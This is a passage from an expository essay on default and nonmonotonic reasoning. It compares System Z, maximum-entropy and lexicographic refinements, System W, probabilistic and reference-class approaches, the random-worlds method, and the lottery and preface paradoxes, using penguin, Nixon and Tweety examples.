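| penguin but not a bird | penguins are birds, and perhaps penguins don't fly | 2 |

The least surprising penguin that doesn't fly has rank 1, and the least surprising one that does has rank 2, so penguins normally don't fly. The penguin rules take precedence over the bird rule without anyone having to state it. The ranks can also be read as orders of magnitude, where rank n stands for a probability of roughly εⁿ. The share of penguins that fly is then about ε² / ε = ε, as the third rule requires.

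The first two steps also test whether the rules are consistent. If rules remain but a round finds none that is tolerated, no probability distribution can make all the rules' conditional probabilities close to 1 at once. The same steps can mechanically check whether a rule follows in System P, because A ⇒ B follows exactly when adding A ⇒ ¬B makes the set inconsistent. For example, if we add "penguin birds fly" to the three rules, the first round removes "birds fly" and the second finds no tolerated rule, so "penguin birds don't fly" follows from the original three.

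System Z ignores irrelevant facts. A red bird that flies breaks no rule and has rank 0, while a red bird that doesn't fly has rank 1, so red birds normally fly. Goldszmidt and Pearl justify this on the grounds that the ranking is the only one that gives every situation the lowest rank the rules allow, which means treating each situation as being as normal as the rules permit. The drawback is that a new rule, such as one saying that red birds don't fly, can now remove a conclusion.

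The ranking also supports reasoning against the direction of a rule. Something that doesn't fly is normally not a bird, since the flightless situations of rank 0 contain no birds. Lehmann contrasts this with Reiter's logic in *Another perspective on Default Reasoning* (1995), since Reiter's defaults can be applied only once their prerequisites are known.

Goldszmidt and Pearl compared the two systems on the penguin rules plus two more, "birds have wings" and "flying animals are airborne", which both have rank 0.

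| Question | System P | System Z |
|---|---|---|
| Do penguins that are birds fly? | no | no |
| Are birds normally penguins? | no | no |
| Do red birds fly? | undecided | yes |
| Are birds airborne? | undecided | yes |
| Do penguins have wings? | undecided | undecided |

### The drowning problem

The last answer is disappointing. Penguins don't fly, but that seems no reason to doubt that they have wings. System Z leaves the matter open because a situation's rank depends only on the highest-ranked rule it breaks. A flightless penguin with wings breaks "birds fly" and has rank 1. A flightless penguin without wings also breaks "birds have wings", but both rules have rank 0, so the second violation doesn't raise the rank and the two situations tie. One exception thus blocks every other rule about birds, which logicians call the drowning problem.

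Even unrelated subjects can drown each other. Suppose the rules are that birds fly and whales are large, and that we know of a bird, Tweety, that doesn't fly and of a whale, Nemo. Whether Nemo is large or small, the highest-ranked broken rule has rank 0, so both situations have rank 1 and System Z gives no answer about Nemo's size. (*Defeasible Reasoning* lists "Nemo is large" among the conclusions that System Z does support, but the definition produces a tie if both facts enter the same query.)

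Some philosophers think that a logic should not try to solve the drowning problem for penguins. *Defeasible Reasoning* reports a growing consensus for this view and gives the example of the rule that birds have strong forelimb muscles. Someone who learns that Tweety can't fly has reason to doubt that Tweety has strong forelimb muscles, because flight and muscles are causally connected. The rule about muscles has the same form as the rule that birds have wings, so a logic can't distinguish them by form alone. The objection shows that any purely formal repair will sometimes go wrong, but it does not show that a logic should draw no conclusion about Nemo.

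Two repairs count violations instead of looking only at the worst one. The first uses the principle of maximum entropy. Goldszmidt, Paul Morris and Pearl applied it to defaults by taking the most even distribution that gives every rule a probability of at least 1 − ε, then letting ε go to 0. In the limit each rule has a weight, and a situation's rank is the sum of the weights of the rules it breaks. The weights are set so that the lowest-ranked situation that breaks a rule ranks exactly one above the lowest-ranked situation that obeys it. "Birds fly" and "birds have wings" each get weight 1, because an ordinary bird obeys them at rank 0. The lowest-ranked penguin that obeys the penguin rules already breaks "birds fly" and has rank 1. The lowest-ranked situation that breaks a penguin rule must therefore have rank 2, so each penguin rule has weight 2.

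The second repair is lexicographic closure, which Salem Benferhat and colleagues (1993) and Lehmann (1995) proposed independently, according to *The lexicographic closure as a revision process*. It keeps the ranks of System Z but counts the broken rules at each rank. It prefers the situation that breaks fewer rules of the highest rank and compares the next rank down only if there is a tie, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then their second. *A reconstruction of the multipreference closure* (2019) describes a class as inheriting "as many as possible" of the properties of more general classes, with preference for the more specific properties.

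| Penguin | System Z rank | Maximum-entropy rank | Broken rules of rank 1, then rank 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bird, wings, doesn't fly | 1 | 1 | 0, 1 |
| bird, no wings, doesn't fly | 1 | 2 | 0, 2 |
| not a bird, no wings, doesn't fly | 2 | 2 | 1, 0 |
| bird, wings, flies | 2 | 2 | 1, 0 |

Both methods prefer the first row to the second, so penguins have wings. They disagree about a penguin known to have no wings, which the second and third rows describe. Under lexicographic closure it is still a bird, because violating two general rules matters less than violating one specific rule. Under maximum entropy both rows have rank 2, so we can't conclude whether it is a bird.

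Under maximum entropy, a flightless penguin without wings is about ε times as probable as one with wings. The repair therefore assumes that being unable to fly has no bearing on whether a penguin has wings. That is roughly true, but the same assumption is false for forelimb muscles, and the method would still imply that penguins have strong forelimb muscles.

Counting violations also makes the answer depend on how the rules are written. *Defeasible Reasoning* gives the example of Jon, a short Swede. If Swedes are normally tall and Swedes are normally fair, maximum entropy implies that Jon is fair, since his height breaks only the first rule. If the two are combined into a single rule that Swedes are normally tall and fair, his height breaks that rule, and nothing follows about his hair. The single rule and the pair are equivalent in System P. System Z also treats them alike, but only because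 no conclusion about his hair follows in either case.

### System W

*Nonmonotonic Inferences with Qualitative Conditionals based on Preferred Structures on Worlds* (Komo and Beierle, 2020) introduced System W, which takes the ranks of the rules from System Z but compares the sets of rules that two situations break instead of counting them. One situation is preferred to another only if, at the highest rank where these sets differ, its set is a proper subset of the other's. B follows from A if every situation with "A and not B" is less preferred than some situation with "A and B".

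To show that penguins have wings, Komo and Beierle take a flightless penguin bird with wings, which breaks only "birds fly", and compare it with every kind of wingless penguin:

- If the wingless penguin flies, it breaks "penguins don't fly", of rank 1. The winged one breaks nothing of that rank.
- If it doesn't fly and isn't a bird, it breaks "penguins are birds", also of rank 1.
- If it doesn't fly and is a bird, it breaks "birds fly" and "birds have wings", a larger set at rank 0.

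The winged penguin is preferred in each comparison. Komo and Beierle proved that System W satisfies System P and supports every conclusion of System Z. It also supports every conclusion of sceptical c-inference, a cautious relative of the maximum-entropy method that accepts only what holds under all suitable choices of whole-number weights. System W also supports some conclusions that System Z doesn't, even in examples that don't involve wings. For a penguin that isn't a bird, System Z gives rank 2 whether or not it flies. System W still concludes that it doesn't fly, because flying would break a second rule of rank 1.

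System W is more cautious than lexicographic closure when one set of broken rules is smaller than another but not contained in it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anne, Phil and Frank would each normally attend a party. We then learn that either Frank is absent or both Anne and Phil are. Under lexicographic closure, we conclude that Frank is absent, because this breaks one rule instead of two. System W leaves the question open because neither set of broken rules contains the other. This is the better answer if we think Anne and Phil, as a couple, often cancel together, because counting their absences as two separate exceptions is then misleading.

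*Inference with System W Satisfies Syntax Splitting* (2022) shows that System W also satisfies syntax splitting. This property requires that if a set of rules falls into two parts with no vocabulary in common, facts and rules from one part make no difference to conclusions about the other. System Z lacks this property, as the case of Tweety and Nemo shows. Under System W, a small Nemo would break "whales are large" in addition to "birds fly", so it follows that Nemo is large whatever we know about Tweety. System W's conclusions still depend on how the rules are worded. With the single rule that Swedes are tall and fair, a short Jon breaks the same rules whatever his hair colour.

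### Nixon in a single ranking

The rules "Quakers are pacifists" and "Republicans are not pacifists" tolerate each other, so both have rank 0. Nixon violates exactly one of them whether or not he is a pacifist, so both possibilities have rank 1. Reiter's definition gives two extensions here, but System Z gives a single ranking in which the two possibilities tie, so neither conclusion follows. None of the refinements resolves the tie, because the two rules have equal weight.

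There is then no extension to choose, and in that sense the multiple extension problem disappears, but whether Nixon is a pacifist remains as open as before. The probabilistic reading also implies that Quaker Republicans are rare, which the extensions do not show. If at most a share ε of Quakers are non-pacifists and at most a share ε of Republicans are pacifists, then anyone in both groups, including Nixon, is an exception in one of them. So at most a share 2ε of the people in at least one group can belong to both.

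Goldszmidt and Pearl let users break such ties by giving each rule a whole-number strength. Users have to supply these numbers, as they do with certainty factors. A rule of strength s must hold with a probability of about 1 − εˢ⁺¹, and the situation that breaks the stronger rule then has the higher rank. If the Quaker rule has strength 2 and the Republican rule strength 1, it follows that Nixon is a pacifist.

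Unlike certainty factors, these strengths cannot overturn specificity. In PRIMO, swapping the strengths of two rules was enough to produce the conclusion that an emu flies. Here, suppose "birds fly" has strength 5 and both penguin rules have strength 0. The least surprising penguin that obeys the penguin rules breaks "birds fly" and so has rank 6. A flying penguin must rank at least one higher, which puts it at 7. Whatever strengths the user picks, a flying penguin is more surprising than one that obeys the penguin rules. Goldszmidt and Pearl proved this for any two conflicting rules when one is more specific than the other by the standards of System P.

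### No real frequency is infinitely close to one

All these methods assume that exceptions are vanishingly rare, which is not true of the defaults people use. *Defeasible Reasoning* acknowledges that the probability that an arbitrary bird can fly is nowhere near infinitely close to 1. It compares the assumption to frictionless planes and ideal gases, and says the problem needs more attention. The entry also cites a view on which frequencies are irrelevant, since "birds fly" might still be true even if a freak accident left every surviving bird unable to fly.

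Goldszmidt and Pearl defend the idealisation on practical grounds. Everyday probabilities vary over a huge range. For example, the probability that an unopened book is about astrology may be less than one in a million, then jump to 0.999 when the reader sees a zodiac sign. They argue that a reasoner often needs only orders of magnitude, since most everyday decisions have low stakes. They accept that many small probabilities of error never add up to a large one in their system, which is the problem the lottery paradox illustrates, but consider this tolerable where chains of reasoning are short.

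System P's proofs also work with ordinary probabilities such as 0.9, so we can check how much the idealisation matters. If the premises each have a probability of at least 0.9, a single use of "and" or "or" gives a conclusion with a probability of at least 0.8, and a single use of cautious monotony gives at least 1 − 0.1/0.9, or about 0.89. The conclusion about penguin birds takes one such step, so it remains reliable at realistic frequencies. But if ten conclusions each have a probability of 0.9, the probability of their conjunction can be as low as zero.

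System Z and its refinements offer no such guarantee, however reliable the defaults are. Even if 99.9999% of birds fly, the share of red birds that fly can be anything from 0 to 1. The conclusion that red birds normally fly depends on the assumption that situations are as normal as the rules permit, so someone who doubts it has to dispute that assumption or check whether red birds actually fly.

There is also a way to drop infinitesimals from the definition altogether. Benferhat, Dubois and Prade (1999), in *Possibilistic and Standard Probabilistic Semantics of Conditional Knowledge Bases*, read A ⇒ B simply as P(B | A) > 1/2, but allow only big-stepped probabilities. In such a distribution, each situation is more probable than all the less probable ones put together. Here is one for an animal known to be a bird:

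| Situation | Probability | All less probable situations together |
|---|---|---|
| not a penguin, flies | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| penguin, doesn't fly | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| not a penguin, doesn't fly | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| penguin, flies | 0.05 | 0 |

Birds fly with probability 0.65, and penguins don't fly with probability 0.25 / 0.30, or about 0.83. Neither figure is close to 1, yet all the rules of System P hold. This is because, in a big-stepped distribution, a statement has a probability above 1/2, given A, exactly when it is true in the most probable situation where A is true. If two statements are both true in that situation, so is their conjunction. The distribution that broke the rule "and", with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, is not big-stepped. Benferhat and colleagues proved that the defaults System P derives from a given set are exactly those that hold in every big-stepped distribution satisfying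 that set. They had called this result surprising in an earlier paper, *From linear possibility distributions to a non-infinitesimal probabilistic semantics of conditional knowledge*.

Big-stepped distributions use ordinary probabilities, but few real populations have such a distribution. Suppose a typical bird has ten features, each present independently in 90% of birds. The most probable situation is that a bird has all ten, with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The less probable situations have a combined probability of about 0.65, so the distribution is not big-stepped, even though each of the ten defaults holds with probability 0.9.

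## Using ordinary probability instead of defaults

ε-semantics and its relatives keep default rules and interpret them with special probabilities. A more radical proposal is to drop the rules and reason with whatever probabilities birds, Quakers and Republicans actually have. Cheeseman (1985), in *In Defense of Probability*, argued that for reasoning under uncertainty "probability is all that is needed".

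A logical proof needs only one valid line of argument, whatever else the reasoner knows. Cheeseman objected that default logic treats evidence the same way, when a reasoner ought to weigh it. The rule that a bird flies unless proved otherwise should become the statement that most birds fly, which is one piece of evidence about a particular bird. The reasoner combines it with everything else known about that bird to get a single probability that it flies. Conflicting evidence raises or lowers this probability but never produces a contradiction, so no rule has to block another and there are no extensions to choose from.

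Cheeseman treats a probability as a measure of belief given particular evidence, and it need not be a frequency. On this view, it makes sense to ask how probable it is that Nixon is a pacifist, even though there was only one Nixon.

Cheeseman also cited a theorem by Richard Cox, which shows that any measure of plausibility must obey the laws of probability if it meets certain conditions. The main ones are that plausibility is a single real number, the extremes of the scale agree with logic, the order of the evidence makes no difference, and equivalent problems get equal answers. Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, still uses the theorem to argue for probability as a core language for AI, while acknowledging that computing with it is generally hard. The single number is the condition most open to dispute. The credal semantics,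 for example, uses a lower and an upper probability. Cheeseman replied that one number is enough to make a decision, and that a measure of its reliability matters only to someone who can still collect more evidence.

### Is a rational nonmonotonic logic impossible?

Morgan (2000), in *The Nature of Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, went further than Cheeseman and offered four proofs that no rational logic can let new premises cancel a conclusion. Morgan accepted that sensible people change their minds. In one example, Sarah expects the shopping mall to be quiet on a weekday morning. She then remembers that it is discount day for seniors and expects a crowd, until she recalls a flu warning that will keep seniors at home.

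Morgan's first proof compares sets of sentences by how believable they are. Write X ≤ Y if the sentences in X, taken together, are no more believable than those in Y. The proof assumes that this ordering is transitive and that adding sentences to a set never makes it more believable. It also places two conditions on the logic:

- Soundness: if the logic allows us to infer A from X, then X ≤ {A} in every rational state of belief.
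- Completeness: if X ≤ {A} in every rational state of belief, then the logic allows us to infer A from X.

The proof takes five steps:

1. Suppose the logic allows us to infer A from X.
2. By soundness, X ≤ {A} in every rational state of belief.
3. Adding the sentences in Y cannot make X more believable, so X ∪ Y ≤ X.
4. By transitivity, X ∪ Y ≤ {A}.
5. By completeness, the logic allows us to infer A from X ∪ Y.

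If "Tweety flies" follows from "Tweety is a bird", it therefore still follows when we add that Tweety is a penguin.

These steps are valid, so a defender of default logic has to reject an assumption, and the best candidate is soundness. Soundness compares how believable the premises and the conclusion are separately, whereas a default concerns how believable the conclusion is given the premises. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 animals are birds, that 950 of the birds fly, and that no other animal does. An animal picked at random is a bird with probability 0.1 and flies with probability 0.095, so "bird" is more believable than "flies". If this is a rational state of belief, soundness forbids the inference from "bird" to "flies", even though 95% of birds fly and nothing has been said about penguins.

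Morgan's second proof uses conditional belief and so avoids this objection. It covers definitions such as "A follows from X if P(A | X) is above 1/2 in every rational state of belief", and assumes that a rational state stays rational after the person learns something new. The rational states then include those of people who already know that Tweety is a penguin. For them, P(flies | bird) is close to 0, so "flies" does not follow from "bird" alone. This argument does not apply to ε-semantics, which considers only distributions in which nearly all birds fly. Conditioning such a distribution on "penguin" may give a rational state of belief, but the result describes penguins rather than birds in general, so it no longer meets that requirement.

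Morgan warned that giving up soundness means accepting inferences that are sometimes irrational. But Morgan's own account of Sarah's reasoning has the same feature. In it, a reasoner considers only some of the situations in which the premises are true, applies ordinary logic to those, and changes the selection when new information arrives. In one version, the reasoner keeps a ranked list of assumptions (penguins don't fly, birds fly, animals don't fly) and adds each in turn if it is consistent with what is already there. This is very close to reasoning with prioritised defaults, and Morgan noted an affinity with the preferential models behind System P. The dispute is therefore largely about whether to call such a method a logic. More practically, Morgan argued that a default contains an empirical assumption, which people should state openly and test.

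### Defaults as raised probabilities

In *Probabilistic Semantics and Defaults*, first presented in 1988, Neufeld and Poole (2013) looked for a reading of "birds fly" that anyone could test and that required no numbers. In their inference graphs, a link from "bird" to "flies" means that P(flies | bird) > P(flies), so learning that something is a bird raises the probability that it flies. A survey can confirm or refute such a link. The link can hold even when most birds don't fly. Suppose that 20 of 100 animals are birds, mostly nestlings, and that 8 of the birds and 10 of the other animals fly. The probability of flying is then 0.18 for an animal in general and 0.4 for a bird.

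A graph can also contain negative links ("emus don't fly") and strict ones ("all emus are birds"). We can also draw conclusions from missing links. Once we know the truth of each thing that points directly to "flies", anything further back makes no difference to the probability of "flies". Neufeld and Poole proved several lemmas about what follows from a graph. In the table, "a raises b" means P(b | a) > P(b).

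| Lemma | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | a raises b | b raises a |
| Negation | a raises b | ¬a raises ¬b |
| Specificity | a raises b, and a logically implies c | "a and c" raises b |
| Irrelevance | a raises b, and d makes no difference to b once we know a | "a and d" raises b |
| Chaining | a raises b, b raises c, and a makes no difference to c once we know whether b is true | a raises c |

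Symmetry holds because "a raises b" and "b raises a" both mean that P(a ∧ b) > P(a) × P(b). Specificity holds because "emu and bird" describes the same animals as "emu". Chaining follows from the equation

P(c | a) − P(c) = (P(c | b) − P(c | ¬b)) × (P(b | a) − P(b))

in which both factors on the right are positive. Neufeld and Poole also showed that the effect weakens along the chain, so a raises c by less than b does.

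Suppose a graph represents four facts: birds fly, emus don't, all emus are birds, and flying things are airborne. The direct link from "emu" to "flies" means that being an emu makes flying less likely, and specificity gives the same answer for "emu and bird". The opposite argument, that emus fly because they are birds and birds fly, relies on chaining. Chaining requires that being an emu makes no difference to flying once we know whether the animal is a bird, and we can't assume this because of the direct link. Chaining does work from "emu" through "doesn't fly" to "isn't airborne". By symmetry, since being an emu makes an animal more likely to be a bird, learning that it is a bird makes it more likely to be an emu. Most birds can still be something other than emus, because the probability may rise only from 1% to 5%.

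In the dove-and-hawk version of the Nixon example, being a Quaker raises the probability of being a dove, and being a Republican raises the probability of being a hawk. The graph does not specify the combined effect of being both, so no lemma applies to Nixon and the system draws no conclusion about his views.

Multiple extensions do not arise, because a link represents an inequality about a probability distribution, not a rule for adding a belief. P(dove | Quaker) > P(dove) and P(hawk | Republican) > P(hawk) can both be true of the same distribution. The consequences of a graph are whatever holds in every distribution that fits it, so there is only one set of them, and the order in which we derive them makes no difference.

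The answers do depend heavily on the independence assumptions. Neufeld and Poole concluded by chaining through "dove" that Quakers are more likely than others to be political. But suppose 30% of people are doves, another 30% are hawks, and only doves and hawks are political, as all of them are. If 40% of Quakers are doves and none are hawks, being a Quaker raises the probability of being a dove from 0.3 to 0.4 but lowers the probability of being political from 0.6 to 0.4. Chaining fails here because, among people who aren't doves, Quakers are less likely to be hawks and therefore less likely to be political.

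Another disputed example concerns Clyde, who is both an African and a royal elephant. Elephants are typically grey, but royal elephants are not. In Neufeld and Poole's graph, being African makes no difference to Clyde's colour once we know that he is royal, so he is less likely to be grey. They thought the example had no right answer in the abstract, since different graphs describe different populations.

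### Shifts in belief without conclusions

An inference graph shows only whether a probability rises or falls. Buying a lottery ticket raises the probability of winning, but nobody should conclude that they will win. Neufeld and Poole were explicit that their system increases belief and does not accept conclusions, so it doesn't help a reasoner who wants to plan on the assumption that Tweety flies. Directions are also hard to combine, because a fact can raise a probability within each of two groups but lower it when the groups are combined, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

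In Morgan's example, what you should say about Tweety depends on the stakes. If you win $10,000 for correctly saying that Tweety flies and lose nothing if you are wrong, you should say so even if it is unlikely. If you win nothing for being right and lose $10,000 for being wrong, you should say that Tweety doesn't fly even if you are fairly sure that it does. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the right answer depends on whether the probability is above 1/2, and an inference graph doesn't contain that information. Cheeseman made the same complaint about non-numerical methods in general, because they can identify the most probable option without showing that it is still very improbable.

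### Reference classes

Statistics are the obvious source for the missing numbers. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed taking them from the reference class, the narrowest class that contains the individual and has suitable statistics. If 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, and all we know about Eric is that he has jaundice, then the probability that he has hepatitis is 0.8. Preferring narrower classes also builds in specificity.

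*Evidential and Practical Certainty* (Kyburg 1989) uses reference classes to reproduce default reasoning. If almost all birds fly and we know only that Tweety is a bird, we can be practically certain that Tweety flies. If we learn that Tweety is an emu, we become practically certain that Tweety doesn't fly, and if we then learn that Tweety is one of the rare flying emus, we return to the first conclusion. Unlike an inference graph, Kyburg's system accepts a conclusion outright once its probability passes a threshold.

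*From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (Bacchus, Grove and colleagues, 1996) explains why choosing the class is harder than these examples suggest. Eric also belongs to the class that consists of him and all jaundiced patients without hepatitis. This class is narrower than the class of all jaundiced patients, and almost none of its members have hepatitis. Kyburg and John Pollock excluded such "either-or" classes. But some are useful, such as the class of babies from either of two populations that share a single statistic for Tay-Sachs disease.

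The narrowest class may also have the least informative statistics. Suppose between 70% and 80% of birds chirp, while all we know about magpies is that between 0% and 99% of them do. Kyburg added a "strength rule" that uses the more precise range for birds, because the range for magpies doesn't contradict it.

In many cases neither class contains the other. Suppose that 15% of people with high cholesterol get heart disease, that 9% of heavy smokers do, and that Fred belongs to both groups. Kyburg's system then puts Fred's probability of heart disease somewhere between 0 and 1. This is the Nixon problem with percentages in place of defaults. Kyburg concluded that we are practically certain of nothing about Nixon's attitude to war, which is also the sceptic's answer in default logic. Bacchus and colleagues thought it wrong to draw no conclusion, since someone who has to act needs guidance even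 when the evidence conflicts.

### Counting worlds

Fahiem Bacchus, Adam Grove, Joseph Halpern and Daphne Koller proposed the random-worlds method, which uses all the available information and does not look for a single best class. It works as follows:

1. Fix a vocabulary and a number N of individuals.
2. List every possible world, meaning every way of deciding which individuals each word applies to and which individual each name refers to.
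3. Discard the worlds that contradict what we know, and treat the rest as equally likely.
4. The degree of belief in a statement is the fraction of the remaining worlds in which it is true.
5. Find the limit of this fraction as N grows.

Statistics in this system are approximate. "80% of jaundiced patients have hepatitis" means that the proportion is within some small tolerance of 0.8, and "birds normally fly" means that the proportion of birds that fly is within some tolerance of 1. N grows first, and then the tolerances shrink towards 0.

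If all we know about Eric is that he has jaundice, the method agrees with Reichenbach. In every remaining world, about 80% of the jaundiced patients have hepatitis, and "Eric" is equally likely to refer to any of them, so the degree of belief is 0.8. For the same reason, a penguin doesn't fly. Bacchus and colleagues proved that a large class of irrelevant facts, such as Eric's height, doesn't change the degree of belief, and that the conclusions with degree of belief 1 obey the rules of System P. The method also avoids the drowning problem, so if birds are normally warm-blooded, we can infer that penguins are too.

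### A number for Nixon

Suppose a proportion α of Quakers and a proportion β of Republicans are pacifists. Bacchus and colleagues proved that the degree of belief that Nixon is a pacifist is

αβ / (αβ + (1 − α)(1 − β))

under these conditions:

- Nixon is the only Quaker Republican, or such people are a negligible share of both groups.
- We have no other information that bears on who is a pacifist.
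- It is not the case that one proportion is 1 and the other is 0.

We can derive the formula by counting. Let there be q Quakers, of whom αq are pacifists. If Nixon is a pacifist, we choose the other αq − 1 pacifists from the remaining q − 1 Quakers. If he isn't, we choose all αq from those q − 1. The ratio of the number of ways to make the first choice to the number of ways to make the second is α to 1 − α. By the same argument, the ratio for Republicans is β to 1 − β. The Quaker and Republican choices concern different people, so we multiply the ratios. The ratio of worlds in which Nixon is a pacifist to worlds in which he isn't is therefore αβ to (1 − α)(1 − β).

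With α = β = 0.8, the formula gives 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. This is higher than either input because the method treats the two groups as independent evidence for the same conclusion.

| Pacifists among Quakers (α) | Pacifists among Republicans (β) | Degree of belief that Nixon is a pacifist |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
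| close to 1 (a default) | 0.2 | 1 |
| close to 1 (a default) | close to 0 (a default) | no limit |

A proportion of 0.5 has no effect, and a default overrides any ordinary statistic. The formula is a case of Dempster's rule, which Ginsberg had applied to the same problem. With Rich's figures of 0.99 and 0.2, it gives 0.961, which lies within Ginsberg's range of 0.952 to 0.962.

When both rules are defaults, α = 1 and β = 0 would give 0/0, so we have to look at the tolerances. Let the proportion of pacifists be at least 1 − τ₁ among Quakers and at most τ₂ among Republicans. Worlds with nearly as many exceptions as the tolerances allow vastly outnumber the rest, so we can put α = 1 − τ₁ and β = τ₂ into the formula. For small tolerances, the result is approximately

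τ₂ / (τ₁ + τ₂)

If the tolerances τ₁ and τ₂ are 0.001 and 0.01, the degree of belief is about 0.91. Swapping them gives about 0.09, and making them equal gives 0.5. As both shrink towards 0, the degree of belief depends on how fast each shrinks relative to the other, so it has no limit without that information.

Bacchus and colleagues relate this missing limit to the multiple extensions of default logic, since both indicate that our knowledge is incomplete. Here we don't know the relative strength of the two defaults. The probability is 1/2 if the user declares them equally strong, and 1 if the user makes the Quaker default much stricter.

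### Filling in the missing numbers

An old objection to probability is that it requires far more numbers than anyone has. Cheeseman answered that a reasoner can fill the gaps with the most even distribution, the one with maximum entropy. If we know that a die is loaded but not which face it favours, we should give each face probability 1/6. We expect to revise these figures after a few throws, so using them doesn't mean we believe the die is fair. Cheeseman regarded such values as a neutral background that lets us identify what information is missing when predictions turn out wrong.

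Counting worlds often gives the same probabilities as maximizing entropy. Grove, Halpern and Koller showed in *Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy* (1994) that if the vocabulary describes only properties of individuals and not relations between them, almost all worlds consistent with what is known have proportions close to those of maximum entropy. The maximum-entropy method for defaults is the special case of counting worlds in which every default has the same tolerance.

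Filling the gaps can give bad answers when an important number is missing. If few people both smoke heavily and have high cholesterol, the formula gives Fred a risk of heart disease of 0.0135 / (0.0135 + 0.7735), or about 1.7%, far below the 15% and 9% for the two groups. This happens because the method, without information on how common the disease is, treats every figure below 50% as evidence against the disease.

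Suppose we add that 5% of the whole population get heart disease. If Fred is ill, he accounts for one case in each group, so one more case must fall among everyone else to reach the same total. Fewer than 5% of them are ill, so there are more than 19 times as many ways to distribute the cases among them with the extra case as without it, and Fred's risk rises to at least 25%. The 0.94 for Nixon falls to 0.8 if 80% of the whole population are pacifists, because being a Quaker or a Republican then makes no difference.

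The method also can't learn statistics from a sample in the most natural way. Suppose 90% of the birds in a sample fly, and Tweety is a bird outside the sample. The method treats birds inside and outside the sample as unrelated, so its degree of belief that Tweety flies is 1/2. Bacchus and colleagues describe a variant that does learn from samples, but it learns too readily, inferring from "all giraffes are tall" that almost everything is tall.

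### Dependence on vocabulary

If we know nothing about an object and "white" is the only word in the vocabulary, the degree of belief that the object is white is 1/2. If we add "red" and "blue", and state that everything that isn't white is one or the other, the degree of belief drops to 1/3, although we have learned nothing about the object.

Cheeseman thought that such problems disappear once the alternatives correspond to real possibilities. If all we know is that a ship is somewhere in the Atlantic, equal areas should have equal probability. If we then learn that the ship was ordered to a particular latitude, but not which one, equal ranges of latitude should have equal probability instead. In each case, our knowledge of the situation determines which possibilities to treat as equally likely. This works for ships, but the natural units for colours or political opinions are less obvious.

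Bacchus and colleagues accept that the problem is serious. They cite a result by Halpern and Koller that essentially every interesting method that goes beyond deduction depends on how we represent a problem. The random-worlds method also gives counterintuitive answers for the most straightforward descriptions of events in time. Bacchus and colleagues report that a more careful description solves the Yale shooting problem, but the user has to know to choose it.

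Some answers depend on the choice of vocabulary more than others. Suppose half of all birds fly, Tweety is a bird, and we know nothing about Opus. If the vocabulary is "bird" and "flies", the degree of belief is 1/2 that Tweety flies and 1/2 that Opus is a bird. If we replace "flies" with "flying bird", the answer for Tweety stays at 1/2 because the statistic about birds determines it. The answer for Opus depends only on the vocabulary, and it rises to 2/3 because two of the three possible descriptions of an individual are now kinds of bird.

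The answer for Nixon depends on both. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the degree of belief that he is a pacifist is 0.69. Suppose we divide people who are not pacifists into hawks and moderates. Quakers and Republicans together include one more non-pacifist if Nixon is a pacifist than if he isn't, because a non-pacifist Nixon would count towards the total in both groups. That extra person can be a hawk or a moderate, which doubles the number of worlds in which Nixon is a pacifist relative to those in which he isn't. The degree of belief rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.08), or about 0.82, with no new information about Nixon, Quakers or Republicans.

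## Whether uncertain conclusions may be combined

A reasoner who knows that Nixon is a pacifist with probability 0.69 must still decide whether to plan on it. People often accept what seems likely enough, drop the number and reason from there. Default logic also reasons from accepted conclusions, but never assigns them probabilities. An extension is closed under logical consequence, so a reasoner can join any two of its members with "and" and use the result as the prerequisite of another default. Sceptical consequences can also be combined, because every extension that contains two sentences contains their conjunction. But a conjunction is never more probable than its less probable part and is usually less probable than either, so a long argument can start from nearly certain premises and reach a conclusion that is almost certainly false.

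### The lottery paradox

Henry Kyburg published the standard example in 1961. Wheeler, in *Two puzzles concerning measures of uncertainty and the positive Boolean connectives*, presents it as a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, exactly one of which will win. Suppose a statement counts as very likely if its probability is above an acceptance threshold of 0.99. Ticket 1 loses with probability 0.999, and so does every other ticket. Three principles then lead to a contradiction:

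1. It is rational to accept a statement that is very likely true.
2. It is not rational to accept a statement that one knows to be inconsistent.
3. If it is rational to accept each of two statements, it is rational to accept their conjunction.

The first principle leads us to accept, for each ticket, that it will lose. The third leads us to accept that they will all lose, which contradicts the fact that one will win. The combined conclusion fails to meet the threshold long before it covers every ticket. Nine given tickets all lose with probability 0.991, but ten all lose with probability 0.99, which is no longer above the threshold.

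A reasoner who treats accepted conclusions as facts will not notice this loss. After the reasoner has ruled out 500 tickets, the next one loses with probability 1 − 1/500 = 0.998, given the conclusions already accepted, so the reasoner rules it out too. The process stops only after 900 tickets. The reasoner is then sure that the winner is among the last 100, although the probability of this is 0.1. Which 100 tickets remain depends on the order in which the reasoner considered them.

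Wheeler notes that most Bayesians reject the first principle and keep the probabilities without accepting anything outright. Kyburg objected that this would leave us with almost no beliefs about the world, and rejected the third principle instead. Accepted beliefs are then still closed under inference from a single premise, because if S implies T, T is at least as probable as S and so is acceptable whenever S is. But Kyburg concluded that an argument with several premises should persuade us only if the conjunction of its premises is itself acceptable.

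Accepting each highly probable conclusion separately can produce a set of beliefs that cannot all be true. In *Probabilistic Inference and Non-Monotonic Inference*, first presented in 1988, Kyburg (2013) defends holding such a set with the example of a technician who measures blood sugar. Each measurement has a probability below 0.001 of being wrong by more than 0.05 units, and the technician has to rely on each one. After a million measurements, the technician should also believe that at least one was off by more than that. David Makinson had made a similar point in 1965 with the preface paradox, in which an author believes every statement in a book but admits in the preface that some must be wrong. If a book makes 5,000 statements, each true with probability 0.999 independently of the rest, the probability that it contains no error is under 1%.

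A strict probabilist would say that the technician should accept nothing and, in each decision, weigh how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. Kyburg agreed that this is better for ten measurements that each have a 25% chance of error. But Kyburg suspected that accepting the measurements was the only computationally feasible policy when there are very many of them and each has a tiny chance of error. Kyburg thought that people would have to build both kinds of system to find out which works better.

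### Lotteries among animals

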